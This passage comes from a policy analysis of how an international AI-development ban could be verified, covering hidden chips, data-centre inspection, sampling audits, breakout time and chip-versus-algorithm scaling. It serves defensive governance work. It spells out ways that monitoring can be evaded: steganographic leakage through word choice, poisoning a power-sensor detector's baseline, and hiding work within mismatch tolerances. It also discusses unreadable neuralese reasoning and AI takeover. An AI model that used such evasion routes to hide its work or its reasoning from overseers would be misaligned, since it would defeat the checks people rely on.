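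Inspectors therefore cannot verify such a low limit by searching for hidden chips. To make a secret run of 10^24 FLOP take at least a year, they would have to rule out any hidden group of more than about 32 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found that detection already becomes much harder below 10,000 chips.

The limit still restricts declared data centres, and it makes any larger secret run a clear violation once discovered. Raising the limit would not solve the problem either, because the same hidden stock would need only about three days to reach a limit 400 times as high. When a state has a large hidden stock, governments gain more from reducing that stock than from adjusting the limit.

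Some people expect espionage to make up for weak physical detection. In the discussion of Plan A, the same critic proposed destroying most AI chips and the factories that make them. The critic thought spies would then have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a secret project, and expected the US and China to be too afraid of AI to start one. One of Plan A's authors thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A, but worried about a project with 100,000 hidden chips. Under Plan A, such a project would gain little advantage because legal AI would keep advancing. During a long halt, the project could make its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient in a decade and come close to automating AI research.

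In the earlier example of two countries, even a leader who saw no danger in racing would comply if the chance of detection were 60 percent, so a 70 percent chance would be enough to deter cheating. But a government that cheated anyway would have up to a 30 percent chance of escaping detection, and a ban that had to last for decades could not survive many such attempts.

### Two secret weapons programmes

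The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. The treaty provided for no inspections, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for years.

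Western governments did not get a detailed inside account until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme by then. If it employed an average of 20,000 people over 16 years, that was one such defection in 320,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret project with 1,000 people would have about a 0.3 percent chance of exposure each year, compared with 63 percent in the whistleblower example.

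That comparison is pessimistic for an AI ban, because the Soviet Union let few of its citizens leave, the convention offered nothing like the asylum and legal protection that the MIRI agreement promises whistleblowers, and biological weapons need much less equipment than a large AI project. But the case shows that a government can keep a very large group of people quiet for more than a decade, even when an accident has made its rivals suspicious.

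Iraq hid a nuclear programme while inspectors were visiting the country. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not check when they visited the complex. The American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when it began bombing Iraq in January 1991, but inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

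The IAEA had been checking whether what Iraq declared was correct, but it had little power to check whether Iraq had declared everything. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI ban would need such access from the start, because both secret programmes lasted about as long as Plan A's whole delay.

Governments can also be wrong when they suspect a country of hiding weapons. In 2003 the US and Britain invaded Iraq after their intelligence agencies concluded that it still had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors had found no stockpiles before the invasion, and neither did searchers afterwards. Iraq could not convince its opponents that its declaration was complete, partly because it had hidden so much before.

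## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Once governments know where the chips are, they still have to find out how the owners use them. To verify that declarations are correct under a ban, governments need to be confident that the chips at declared sites run only permitted work.

A forbidden training run could use a tiny share of a large site's computation. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The MIRI agreement's ceiling for a new model, 10^24 FLOP, is 0.03 percent of that.

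Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the problem into two tasks. Auditors must check that the work they can see matches what the operator declares, and that no other work is hidden from them. No method yet does both well, so auditors would have to combine several.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors who stay at a site can count chips, watch deliveries, check the cabling and record who touches the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

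Resident inspectors have a good precedent. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how Americans spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the equivalent job in Utah.

Those inspectors could recognise a missile by sight, but AI inspectors could not tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or answering customers. They would also need access to code and records. AI Frontiers suggests that they start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether these are research into better AI.

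An operator could respond by splitting a large job into many small ones. Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could probably detect customers who do this (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). But if the cloud company's government is behind the violation, foreign inspectors can't rely on the company to report it.

### Limiting the links between chips

Training a very large model usually takes many racks of chips, which exchange updates to the model's weights after every step. Serving customers mostly means sending text, which needs far less bandwidth. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast cables between racks and limit the speed of the remaining ones.

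Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second for each rack. If a rack has 72 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes about four bytes, the rack needs less than 1 megabyte a second. An uncompressed update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take 28 hours to send, and training needs many thousands of updates.

Developers can train with much less communication by having each rack train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange compressed updates with the others. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way, with updates compressed 146-fold and exchanged every 30 steps. With the same method, a trillion-weight model would need about 46 minutes to send each update under the limit. If a training step took ten seconds, the racks would compute for only five minutes between updates, so training would be roughly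 ten times slower, though still possible. Only 20 copies of Covenant-72B were trained at once, so it is unclear how well the method would work across thousands of racks.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that such measures might take about a year to install. Developers would then need at least another year to find ways around them, unless AI sped up their research. Governments should not count on that second year, since AI already does some of the research.

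### Recording the traffic

If inspectors cannot see inside the machines, they can still record everything that goes in and out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this, which works as follows:

1. Taps on every data cable between the site and the outside world copy the traffic.
2. A processor turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data are.
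3. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the operator must produce data that match them.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because simple glass splitters in the optical cables let each side see exactly what the other's equipment sends. The device also makes it harder to hide messages in the traffic by releasing data on a fixed schedule and overwriting the free fields in each packet with random numbers that both sides help to generate.

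The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the site. They do not prevent the work itself, and some information can still get out. An AI can often word an answer in several equally plausible ways, so an operator could hide information in the choice of wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape after checks. At a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An operator who sent signals by faking hardware failures could get out only about a thousand bits a day.

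The design still needs testing in hardware. A software simulation of part of it handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other companies' equipment already processes traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Re-running a random sample

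Hashes become useful when inspectors can check the data behind them. MIRI's working paper describes how they could do this. The inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into isolated computers inside the data centre, along with an account of what the chips were doing. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and determine whether the work was permitted. They then compare their conclusions and release a result only if they agree. The machine that repeats the calculation is not given the operator's claimed answer, so it cannot copy it.

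Inspectors need to check only a small sample. If a fraction f of the records contain a violation and inspectors check n records, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For example, if f is 0.1 percent, each check has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the violation. The chance that 5,000 checks all miss it is 0.999^5000, or 0.7 percent, so P is 99.3 percent. The total number of records barely affects P, provided it is much larger than the sample.

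| Share of records with a violation | 1,000 checks | 5,000 checks | 50,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

For the site with 100,000 H100s, 5,000 checks over a year would have just under an 80 percent chance of catching a run of 10^24 FLOP, if every record covered the same amount of computing. Reaching 99 percent would take roughly 15,000 checks. Both numbers of checks are small compared with the millions of jobs the site may handle each day.

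The formula works only if the records are complete. If the operator leaves a forbidden run out of the records entirely, f is zero and no sample will find it.

The sample must also be random, because an operator who could predict which records the inspectors would pick could keep forbidden work out of them. The operator therefore has to hand over the hashes before anyone chooses the sample, and neither side should control the random numbers that decide it. If records differ in size, the chance of picking each one should be proportional to the computing it represents. Otherwise an operator could hide a whole training run in one record out of a million.

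The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation in their sample. If they recognise only half, 5,000 checks have a 92 percent chance of catching the 0.1 percent violation.

Honest work can also fail a check, because chips sometimes round numbers differently when they repeat a calculation. If this affected one honest record in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 would produce at least one false alarm 39 percent of the time. A mismatch can therefore start an investigation, but it does not prove cheating.

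Auditors can reduce false alarms by accepting small differences, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does in its method for checking AI services, but this tolerance can also hide cheating. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, about 1 percent of output can differ in current prototypes without looking suspicious, so an undeclared model could produce 1 percent of a site's answers. A commenter replied that the 1 percent applies to the tokens within each answer, so an answer from a different model would contain far more mismatches and stand out. The objection seems right, although a cheat might still change a few tokens in every answer, as in the smuggling problem above.

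Operators could remove most of this uncertainty by making their calculations exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this and supposedly slows its models very little. Training is harder to check than inference because much more data must move between chips. One suggestion in the online discussion of MIRI's design was to start by checking inference, and to audit finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

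### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors use compute accounting to test whether an operator's records are complete. They multiply the number of chips by the hours in a period to get the total chip-hours available, then compare this with the work the operator has logged. A large gap may mean the operator is hiding work.

A small gap does not rule out a forbidden job, because chips rarely work at full capacity. Generating text often uses less than half of a chip's capacity for arithmetic, so a forbidden job could run beside a permitted one on the same chip without adding any chip-hours.

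Electrical measurements may reveal unpermitted training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detection program learned the patterns of permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When Kimpson ran the program continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of training mixed in with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

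Earlier detectors instead learned from examples of training. Kimpson notes that they were 97 or 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests, but that one caught only 43 percent of training when it was disguised in a way its examples had not included.

The weak point of Kimpson's method is the recording of permitted work that the program learns from. An operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors make this recording can make the program miss later training. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recording used to set the alarm level cut detection of one disguised run from 100 percent to zero. The program still raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

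The experiment used one chip and a tiny model, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool it. Such an operator would have some control over the chip's power use. In one demonstration, an AI scheduled the arithmetic of a real training run so that the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. Kimpson's detector relies on finer signals, which may be harder to fake. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour.

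Inspectors could also disrupt hidden jobs by periodically filling a machine's memory with random numbers, which would erase any training in progress. They would then demand some of the numbers back at short notice, which the machine could provide only if it had stored them. MIRI expects wiping to take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a whole group of racks and hours for storage drives. In a first test, the engineering company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours for one rack, and more than 100 terabytes of storage could have escaped the wipe.

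### Checks inside the chips

Some AI chips, including the H100, can already sign a statement about the code they are running. The chip signs it with a secret key, inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. This can help a customer who trusts the manufacturer. But researchers keep finding ways to break into these protected areas, and China could suspect Nvidia of helping American operators forge the statements.

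A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that checks the chip's work as it happens. Both countries would inspect the second processor beforehand, but it is hard to prove that it works as claimed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single technique could rule out sabotage by a highly capable state. A factory can alter a chip's behaviour without changing its visible layout, by changing the impurities in its silicon. MIRI points out that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

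MIRI therefore advises against waiting for such a processor and relies instead on splitters and on computers that check each other. Built-in checks may be more useful later in a long ban. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments might have more robust chip security features after two years of work.

### What inspectors could use now

The table summarises how ready each method was in late 2026.

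| Method | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Ready | Cannot see what a chip is calculating |
| Limits on links | About a year to install | Slows low-communication training perhaps tenfold |
| Network recording | Design, with a partial software simulation | Up to 40 megabits a second could leak from a large site |
| Re-running samples | Early prototypes | About 1% of output can differ without suspicion |
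| Current sensors | Tested on one chip | One false alarm per 8.8 hours; a tainted recording blinds them |
| Memory wiping | First tests | About 24 hours for a rack |
| Checks inside chips | Basic versions on sale | Rival states have little reason to trust them |

The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting about several of these methods, counted just over 100 researchers and engineers. MIRI wants equipment that governments can install within weeks or months and that costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth.

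On one view, an agreement signed today would have to begin by shutting down the data centres until these tools exist. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the switches and make surprise visits, and satellites could be used to detect heat from the cooling systems. Checking that chips are switched off would be far simpler than working out what running chips are doing.

This view is largely right about the biggest training sites if the limit is as low as the MIRI agreement's. If a site with 100,000 H100s stayed open, inspectors would have to be sure that the operator was not misusing even 1 percent of the chips, since a thousand of them can perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Inspectors cannot be sure of that with existing methods if a government is determined to deceive them.

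But some data centres could stay open for inference if inspectors removed the fast links between racks. A rack with the capacity of 100 H100s would need about four months to reach the limit by itself, so a monthly wipe would interrupt it long before then. If each wipe took a day, the rack would lose about 3 percent of its working time. Operators would first have to move the storage drives out of the racks, because data on them might survive the wipe.

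Partial closure would leave more room for cheating than a full shutdown, but it would keep some existing AI services running, as the MIRI agreement promises. Governments might also find partial closure easier to accept, and they could reopen the closed sites as equipment arrived.

### A cap on capabilities research

A slowdown that allows some training calls for different checks. Larsen and Dean worked some out in November 2026 for their proposed cap on capabilities research. In their example, a company that uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers would cut the research share to 19 percent and raise the customer share to 51 percent.

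They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S.

The proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every job, recording the type of chip, the hours used and who ran it.
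2. AI systems and people sort the jobs. Any job that makes AI more capable counts towards the cap, even if it also improves safety.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

If a tenth of the computing in those projects were really capabilities research, the sampling formula gives a 96 percent chance that a sample of 30 would include some of it. The chance falls to 26 percent if the share is a hundredth.

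Larsen and Dean do not think these basic steps are robust enough, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They examine seven kinds of attack, including mislabelled research and the use of another company's computers. They argue that further auditing measures against these attacks could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure. That figure is their estimate, not a measurement from a real audit, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

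If the 6 percent refers to a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent. The cap would still slow the company down considerably. Under a ban, the same error would be far too large, because 6 percent of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two days.

Sorting the jobs into safety and capability research may be the hardest step, since much research improves both. The AI Futures Project tried to avoid this problem in its August proposal, which would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the computing they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing to make AI more capable would then help its competitors.

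Lifland argues that almost every limit short of switching off the chips needs this kind of accounting. For instance, to enforce a rule that companies may use only older models for research, auditors must know that no newer model is doing research on a machine they have overlooked. Lifland also prefers limits on research to limits on training alone, which would let better methods accumulate and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

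IFP would reallocate computing only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In a scenario where racing ahead has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking computing from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But taking computing from customers does not delay new capabilities, so it would not help a project that needs decades. The result also depends on safety research reducing the danger as quickly as the model assumes.

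### Inspection and secrecy

The records that show whether work is permitted also contain information operators want to keep secret, such as model weights, training methods and customers' conversations. Lawfare describes the general remedy as running agreed code on the private data and showing inspectors only the result, along with proof that the right code and data were used.

MIRI would do this with at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers, placed inside the data centre. The operator would trust one, the inspectors another and a third party the last. All the groups would receive the same data through one-way links, and nothing would leave until their results matched. If the records passed, the inspectors would learn only that they had passed. If not, the inspectors might receive just the hashes of the suspicious records.

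A computer rigged to cheat could still leak information through deliberate disagreements, each of which sends one bit. MIRI suggests agreeing in advance on how many to tolerate before investigating.

How much leakage matters depends on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of text that explains a new training method would take less than half a minute. Weights are therefore much easier to protect than ideas. Plan A partly avoids this problem by making research public, though customers' data would still need protection.

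Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that a calculation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it, might eventually replace the shared computers. In one small experiment, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the calculation. But random sampling might make the method practical, because the operator would have to prove only a tiny fraction of the work.

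### Lessons from nuclear verification

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and co-author James McKeon warn that people working on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In the other, arms control, rival states check each other under rules they have negotiated, which may allow very intrusive inspections or rely entirely on distant sensors.

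Larsen and Dean's audits would mostly take place within one country, where a government can punish a company that lies. No such authority exists between the US and China, and inspectors could not assume that the host government wanted them to find the truth. Methods that work for domestic audits may therefore be too weak for a treaty.

Panda also argues against planning around the worst case. Governments find it hard to dismiss frightening possibilities when a technology is this consequential, and uncertainty about a rival's capabilities may push them into costly responses. Verification can reduce that uncertainty but not remove it. Demanding certainty before signing would leave both countries with no agreement and less information about each other.

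This argument needs care when applied to superintelligence, because a single missed violation could defeat the whole project. But a system does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. MIRI notes that a government cheating in secret has to get past every check each time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. If three independent methods each had a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 97 percent of the time. That figure holds only if the methods are independent, and a host government that controlled the building might be able to defeat several at once.

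The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time, without trying to trace every gram. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise decide how much hidden computing would be dangerous and design the checks to find that amount. They would have to keep lowering the figure as algorithms improved.

Panda thinks politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology to nuclear verification, and expects the same to be true of AI. The technical work is still worth doing now. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Panda and McKeon recommend preparing now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange of verification experts.

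## How quickly a violator could finish

Detecting a violation helps only if other governments still have time to stop it. Breakout time is the time from a decision to break the ban until a dangerous system exists. A ban can stop a violator only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Detection ends when other governments have evidence they believe, the decision ends when they have chosen a response, and the action ends when the response has stopped the work. If detection takes 30 days, the decision takes 14 and the action takes 7, the total is 51 days. A violator who can finish in 50 days will succeed, even if inspectors eventually catch every violation.

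Governments can decide in days, but often take much longer. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after an American plane photographed Soviet missile sites there. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition took more than five months to begin bombing, although nobody doubted that the invasion had happened.

A country could break the ban openly or in secret. If it expelled inspectors and started training on its declared chips, other governments would find out almost immediately, but it could use its whole stock of chips. A secret project would have fewer chips and need longer, but other governments might take years to find it. For the ban to work, they have to be able to stop the violator before it finishes in either case.

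The deadline for stopping a violator may come before anyone builds a superintelligence. A violator could copy its model's weights and new training methods to another site just before its data centres were attacked, then continue the project there. Other governments therefore have to act while they can still stop the project by destroying or seizing its chips.

### The comparison with nuclear breakout

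The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on how many centrifuges the country has, how good they are and how much partly enriched uranium it starts with. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited all of these. The US government estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. After the US left the deal in 2018, Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched more uranium, and by 2024 the US Secretary of State put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

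The IAEA sets its inspection goals in a similar way. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if the country would first have to enrich it.

Limiting a country's equipment could also give other governments more time to respond to an AI violation, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Physicists can calculate breakout time from a country's equipment because they know how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence requires. A country with enough uranium must still build a working weapon, which gives others more time, and one bomb would not let it overpower every other country. Unlike centrifuges, AI can help develop better versions of itself, so a violator might make its fastest progress near the end.

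### If existing chips stay under watch

The MIRI agreement would leave existing chips in monitored data centres. A government could break the agreement by expelling the inspectors, reconnecting the racks and starting training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this might leave other countries too little time to intervene, but they do not estimate how much time there would be.

One way to estimate how long a violator would need is to divide the work into two stages. The violator first needs an AI that can do all of AI research by itself, and then has to get from there to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and co-wrote Plan A, discussed both stages on a Lawfare podcast recorded in August 2026. He guessed that AI would probably start improving itself in this way around 2028, and that the second stage might then take between a few months and a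 year.

On those guesses, a violator who restarted work from late-2026 technology with the whole industry's chips might need two or three years. It might need longer, because Kokotajlo's dates assume that companies keep adding chips. If a halt began only after AI could do all the research, only the second stage would remain, and breakout could take months.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses simulations to estimate how fast AI would progress if AI did the research while computing power stayed the same. Averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but it would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. If superintelligence were five years of ordinary progress away, the second stage would take 20 months at three times the usual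 speed and six months at ten times.

A large training run would add little to these times. A million H100s, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, could supply 4 × 10^26 FLOP in about five days. The same chips could then run the new model. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that training could leave enough spare hardware to run a large number of copies. Under the assumptions used earlier for sixteen chips, even 100,000 H100s could run a million copies of a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time.

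A secret project would move much more slowly than the leading companies did before the deal. Kokotajlo guesses that with a tenth as much computing power, AI research would go about a third as fast. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter writing for the Plan A team expects a covert project to have about a thirtieth of the computing power those companies had. By Kokotajlo's rule, its research would go about a fifth as fast, so a stage that took the companies a year would take it about five.

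Five years would be enough time to respond if inspectors found the project in its first few years. The commenter estimated around a 10 percent chance that such a project would produce an AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The Plan A team thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much weaker by then. On these figures, the open collapse of the deal is a bigger danger than a secret project.

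The MIRI agreement lets companies keep making AI chips as long as the chips go to monitored sites. This is a weakness, because a growing stock of chips would shorten breakout time even if every chip were at a monitored site. Governments could prevent this by limiting the total number of chips, allowing companies to make only enough to replace those that wear out.

### If computing power keeps growing

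Breakout time could shrink much faster under Plan A, which lets the world's computing power grow throughout the 2030s while holding back software progress. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson compared the extra chips to dry tinder that builds up while a fire is held back and makes it spread faster if it gets through.

Davidson starts with growth rates from a supplement to Plan A, in which computing power grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It grows about fivefold again the next year and about 60 percent a year after that, increasing nearly 100-fold again by 2040. Davidson reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

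If each tenfold increase multiplies the speed by s, and computing power has grown by a factor of R, then

speed-up = s^(log10 R)

If s is 5, the process would be 25 (5²) times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and 625 (5⁴) times as fast in 2040. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The result depends heavily on the figure of five. In the podcast, recorded the month after Davidson's article appeared, Kokotajlo guessed that a tenfold increase would make research only about three times as fast. The table compares the two figures.

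| Year | Growth in computing power since 2030 | One-year process, if tenfold gives 5 times the speed | One-year process, if tenfold gives 3 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

A 51-day response would come too late in 2033 on either figure. Even the eight days Kennedy took to announce the blockade would be too long in 2040.

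Neither figure comes from an experiment, because no company has yet fully automated AI research. Computing power runs both the AI researchers and their experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models that use both of these inputs, along with the share of research tasks that AI can do, to calculate how quickly software improves. In such models, the effect of extra chips depends on how well more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

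Some steps also take time regardless of how many chips are available. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) discusses two things that could slow such an explosion, a shortage of computing power for experiments and training runs that last for months. Extra chips would relieve the shortage, but they would shorten a training run of a given size only up to a point, because each training step needs the result of the previous one.

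If a tenth of the original year is waiting that more chips can't shorten, the process would take at least about five weeks. That minimum seems more plausible than 14 hours, which would require a violator to get past nearly every delay on the first attempt, but it is still shorter than the 51 days in the example.

The growth rates are also uncertain. The supplement's range for the years after 2034 implies total growth of between 2,500-fold and 40,000-fold by 2040. The one-year process would then take 5 to 37 hours using the fivefold figure, or 2 to 9 days using the threefold one.

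Davidson's calculation also uses the world's total computing power, but a country that broke the deal would have only its own share. According to Davidson, Plan A has the US holding 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040, compared with 80 percent before the deal. That would make American computing power about 4,400 times its starting level, rather than 10,000 times. A process that took a year on the original American stock would take about a day on the fivefold figure or a week on the threefold one.

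Other parts of Plan A could make a breakout faster than the calculation implies. A violator could use all the published but forbidden methods at once, and so start with much better software than the deal had allowed anyone to run.

More actors would also be able to break out once dozens of companies had caught up with the leaders. If each project had a 0.1 percent chance a year of attempting a secret breakout, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be 2 percent with two projects and 21 percent with 24.

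Short breakout times also make a deal less stable. A government that thinks a rival could finish within a week has a reason to start first, even if it would rather nobody did. Plan A tries to counter this by ensuring that each country could quickly destroy the data centres holding the other's new computing power if the deal collapsed.

How much harm the extra chips do depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up 100 times could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, building thousands of times as many chips could create the danger the deal was meant to avoid.

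### Whether to scale hardware or software

If a slowdown still lets AI become more capable, the gains can come from more chips or better algorithms. Plan A relies mainly on adding chips. Davidson instead suggests starting with a ban on new chip factories and on expanding computing power, while letting algorithms improve slowly.

The main argument for adding chips is that it may keep AI's reasoning readable. Many current models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, and people or other AIs can check this "chain of thought" for signs of a harmful plan. With enough chips, developers could make models more capable by making them larger, while still having them reason in text. Developers who had to rely on better algorithms might turn to "neuralese", in which a model carries its reasoning from one step to the next as long lists of numbers that people can't read directly.

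Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage for hardware, but expects that researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems. If developers add chips first, researchers would have help from highly capable AIs whose reasoning they can read. If developers improve software first, researchers would have help from less capable AIs, but could take more time because a breakout would be slower.

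Another argument for adding chips is that better algorithms can leak to covert projects. Suppose governments want developers to have 10,000 times as much effective computing power after a decade. A secret project with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains nothing if the increase comes entirely from new chips, but its stock becomes 10,000 times as effective if the increase comes entirely from better algorithms and the project obtains them all.

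Governments could reduce this leakage. Davidson suggests improving security, strongly favouring algorithms that work only on large clusters, and tailoring software so closely to the chips at legal sites that it would run very inefficiently on others. Favouring large-cluster algorithms could help because many past gains seem to have depended on scale, but a project with more than a million hidden chips could use many of those algorithms too.

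Davidson favours starting with software because that is easier to reverse. If governments found they could not align neuralese systems, they could build more chips and switch to larger models, though this would take a while. If they had started with chips and then found they could not detect or stop a breakout in time, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories whose owners would fight to keep them.

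This argument has a serious weakness for a long ban, because governments cannot make people forget an algorithm. They can destroy chips, though this is politically difficult. Letting software advance first allows governments to add chips later, but it permanently lowers the number of chips that a covert project needs.

Limiting chips might also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models an AI's time horizon, a measure developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR of how long a task the AI can complete. In the model, spending on computing power also drives improvements in algorithms, so time horizons grow more slowly if computing power does. A ban on new chips might then leave governments with less to restrict. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so it is not evidence that limiting chips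 would prevent one.

One participant in the online discussion of Plan A thought that heavy restrictions on chip supply could, in many cases, gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. Algorithmic progress would have to slow a great deal for that to happen, because if efficiency kept tripling each year, a fixed stock of chips would become almost 60,000 times as effective in ten years.

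Adding chips speeds up an open breakout and improving software strengthens a secret project, so the better choice depends on which violation is more likely. The Plan A team estimates a 50 percent chance that the deal fails or weakens and a 10 percent chance that a secret project succeeds. These figures favour Davidson's approach for a slowdown of about ten years, but not conclusively, because the 10 percent estimate assumes that Plan A holds software back and would probably rise if software advanced instead.

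A project such as human enhancement does not require AI to become more capable during the delay, so governments protecting it could limit both chips and algorithms.

### Dismantling chips and factories

Governments could lengthen breakout time most directly by destroying AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to build the infrastructure it needed, which would make it much easier for others to intervene.

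They do not say how they arrived at a decade, but the estimate is plausible if the destruction includes the equipment makers. TSMC took more than three years to build its first factory in Arizona and begin large-scale production, with all its suppliers still in business. A country that also had to replace ASML's machines would need much longer. It would still have a head start, because engineers would remember how the old machines worked and know that the technology was possible. Governments would therefore have to keep watching those engineers and any remaining designs.

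With a breakout time of ten years, even slow governments could respond. If inspectors took a year to notice a new chip factory and governments negotiated for two more, they would still have seven years left to stop the violator. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because they could look for large factories instead of working out what millions of running chips were doing.

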